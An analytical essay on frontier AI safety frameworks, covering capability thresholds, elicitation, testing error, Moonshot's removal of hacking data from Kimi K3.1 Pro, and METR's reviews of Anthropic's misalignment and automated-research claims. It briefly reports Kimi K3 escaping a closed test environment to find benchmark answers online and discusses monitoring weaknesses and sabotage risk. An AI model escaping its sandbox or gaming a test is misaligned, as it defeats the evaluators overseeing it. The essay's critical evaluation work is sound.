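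Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once a model can solve 50 of 100 hacking tasks. The developer first has to choose the tasks, and any that need a skill the model lacks will hold its score down, even if a real attacker would never need that skill. A test can also become useless because models solve nearly all of it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document of that name, this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research.

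The score also depends on how hard testers try to draw out the model's ability, a process called elicitation. A model with a one-in-ten chance of solving each task will score about 10 percent if it gets one attempt per task. With ten independent attempts, it will solve 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, which puts it over the threshold. Attackers can often keep trying because they can easily tell when a break-in has worked. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its own tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. It believed there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models.

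The cut-off of 50 is a choice, and chance can put a model on either side of it. A model that solves 55 percent of such tasks on average will solve fewer than 50 of a random 100 about 13 percent of the time. If the developer used three separate sets of tasks and relied on the lowest score, the chance of scoring below 50 would rise to about 35 percent. Lowering the cut-off to 45 would reduce the chance of missing this model on a single set to under 2 percent, but would cause more false alarms.

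The version of a model that a developer tests may differ from the one people use, because the developer might test an early copy and then give the model more training or better tools. Safety frameworks can also miss models that only the company's staff use. Anthropic's policy covers such a model in its regular risk reports only if the company determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. This includes, at a minimum, any model the company uses for large-scale research without human direction.

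A model may also do worse in a test than it would in real use.

### Acting before the threshold

Developers can leave a margin for these errors by setting a warning level below the threshold. Google DeepMind (2024) planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) said it also applied safeguards before models reached critical levels, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards for biology in June 2025, as its models approached the High level.

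BIS's notification band works similarly, but the notice goes to officials who can stop the sale. An early-warning test alerts only the company that wants to release the model. But a developer has much less reason to stay below a warning level than Nvidia had to stay below the band, because the warning only leads to more testing.

A developer can also apply safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could keep the lighter safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. But it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like, so it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.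 Webull reports that by August Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

This resembles the presumption of control that BIS applies at chip factories, except that Anthropic has only to satisfy itself, rather than a regulator that can hold it accountable for a wrong answer. Applying a safeguard early also achieves little if the safeguard does not work. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier.

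#### How often to test again

Anthropic's original policy called for retesting after three months or a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with improvements in training methods. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a model that passed and the threshold. Because this buffer was larger than the growth allowed between tests, a model that had only just passed could not reach the threshold before the next test, as long as its abilities grew smoothly.

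The latest policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year. If the rate of progress doubled, two years of growth would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold.

| Growth in effective compute | Time at 9-fold a year | Time at 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (original retest interval) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6-fold (original buffer) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

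A trigger based on compute therefore makes tests more frequent when progress speeds up, unlike a fixed schedule. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months. In six months, effective compute would grow threefold at the normal rate and ninefold at the doubled rate, and ninefold growth would exceed the old buffer. The policy closes part of this gap by requiring an extra analysis when the company releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those already analysed.

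Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024 because it did not think the science of testing was mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale, which would make any buffer unreliable.

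AI developers have more need to retest their models than export officials have to retest chips, because a developer can keep improving a model while people use it, whereas a chip does not become more powerful after it leaves the factory.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: a lower score or a lower danger?

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it would publish the model's weights by 4 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. The company measured the effect with its own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

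| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made over K3. DeepSeek's model, which is also free to download, scored between the versions with and without the cuts. If Moonshot's limit was the performance of the best free model, the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above that limit to just below it. This does not show that Moonshot aimed for DeepSeek's score. But a limit set by the best free model rises whenever any developer releases a stronger one, and every other developer can then release a model that is equally strong.

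A lighter drone hits the ground with less energy whoever is flying it, but a model's hacking score is less closely tied to the damage an attacker can do with it. One reason is that attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 81 percent chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 96 percent of the time, more often than the original model would with one. The real gain would be smaller, because the model fails some tasks every time. Attackers can also restore what Moonshot removed by fine-tuning the model on published attacks or letting it look those attacks up. Constantin reports that K3 had already escaped from a closed test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

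Much of the model's hacking ability probably comes from general programming skill, since it solved 81 percent of the tasks even without the attack material. Moonshot left that skill in place, and K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

In Moonshot's favour, removing knowledge is probably harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because a user has to supply the missing knowledge instead of just overcoming the refusal. A model that fails more often also slows an attacker down and gives defenders more failed attempts to notice.

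Evaluators could test how much these obstacles matter by fine-tuning the released weights on attack material and recording how much computing it takes to get back to 90.5 percent. If a few hundred dollars' worth is enough, the cuts will stop only casual users. Evaluators could also ask teams of people to attack a practice network, giving some the released model, some the uncut version and some the best free alternative. If the teams with the released model did no worse than those with the uncut one, the cuts would have lowered the score without reducing the danger. Such experiments are most useful before a developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

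### How much outsiders can check

Outside evaluators of AI models have a harder task than the laboratories that test H200s before export, because they usually have to judge an argument using evidence the developer selected.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), by three METR researchers, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The researchers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not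 confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Nobody outside Anthropic could have known this without a review like theirs. But the researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could check whether the conclusions followed from the evidence in the report, but not whether Anthropic had left anything out of it. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions and the researchers did not change their conclusions.

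METR had much better access for its next study, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but it could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

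Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot be one because it is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company, or with family, romantic or household ties to its employees, but does not mention friendship.

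METR has still contradicted Anthropic in public on important points. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR criticised the company's February report on automated research for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Gyges' objection about authority is harder to answer, because BIS can block an export while METR can only publish its disagreement.

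### Judgment or fixed numbers

Anthropic's policy used to have more fixed rules. The original version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic loosened many of the details in 2024 and rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

Anthropic favors judgment partly for technical reasons. It argues that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or give false alarms, and that the most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Testing every three months had also left its teams too little time to improve the tests. The 40-bit encryption limit and the EU's compute threshold support the argument against fixing tests in advance, since both went out of date within a few years.

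Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity on the day of the rewrite, adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the old commitments were therefore less binding than many people thought.

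Critics reply that loose wording gives outsiders no clear standard for holding a company accountable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's High threshold for hacking is vague and depends on a model "automating" the work, although AI could help human hackers enormously before it could replace them. It also says it is very unclear how much assurance about safeguards would be enough. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework it is named after, welcomes the new tracked levels but concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

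The rewrite also reduced what Anthropic loses by crossing a threshold. If its models cross the automated research threshold, it must obtain a full outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. It has promised to delay development only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic therefore has less reason to manipulate a test, although the threshold is also a weaker constraint on the company.

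#### A dispute over "double"

The threshold for automated research includes a number, since one way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing and a threefold gain from better methods, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If computing still grew only threefold, better methods would have to provide a 27-fold gain, equal to three normal years of improvement in methods.

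According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and thought automation was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. In a securities filing that week, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls its early warning threshold.

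Anthropic and Cotra could both be reading the definition honestly. "About twice" could mean 1.9 or 2.1. The policy also compares the current pace with the fastest pace Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much, which may not be the previous year's pace. Anthropic must also judge whether the trend is likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic had also narrowed the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date of the models METR reviewed. Under the new wording, AI tools that double the pace of progress do not count if they only keep it constant when it would otherwise have halved. Anthropic explained that it wanted to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a constant pace might simply continue. This reason is sensible, and the change does not settle the dispute, because METR found that the overall pace had doubled.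 But outsiders have to trust a company's motives when it changes its own limit while its models are close to it.

A developer could keep some flexibility and still give outsiders something to check. Before training a model, it could publish the test, the cut-off and the amount of elicitation it will use. Its staff could then add safeguards on their own judgment, but not remove them. The developer would still need to replace tests that models had saturated, and an outside body could approve those changes. Anthropic's policy goes further in principle, saying that third parties should probably decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether each case is good enough.
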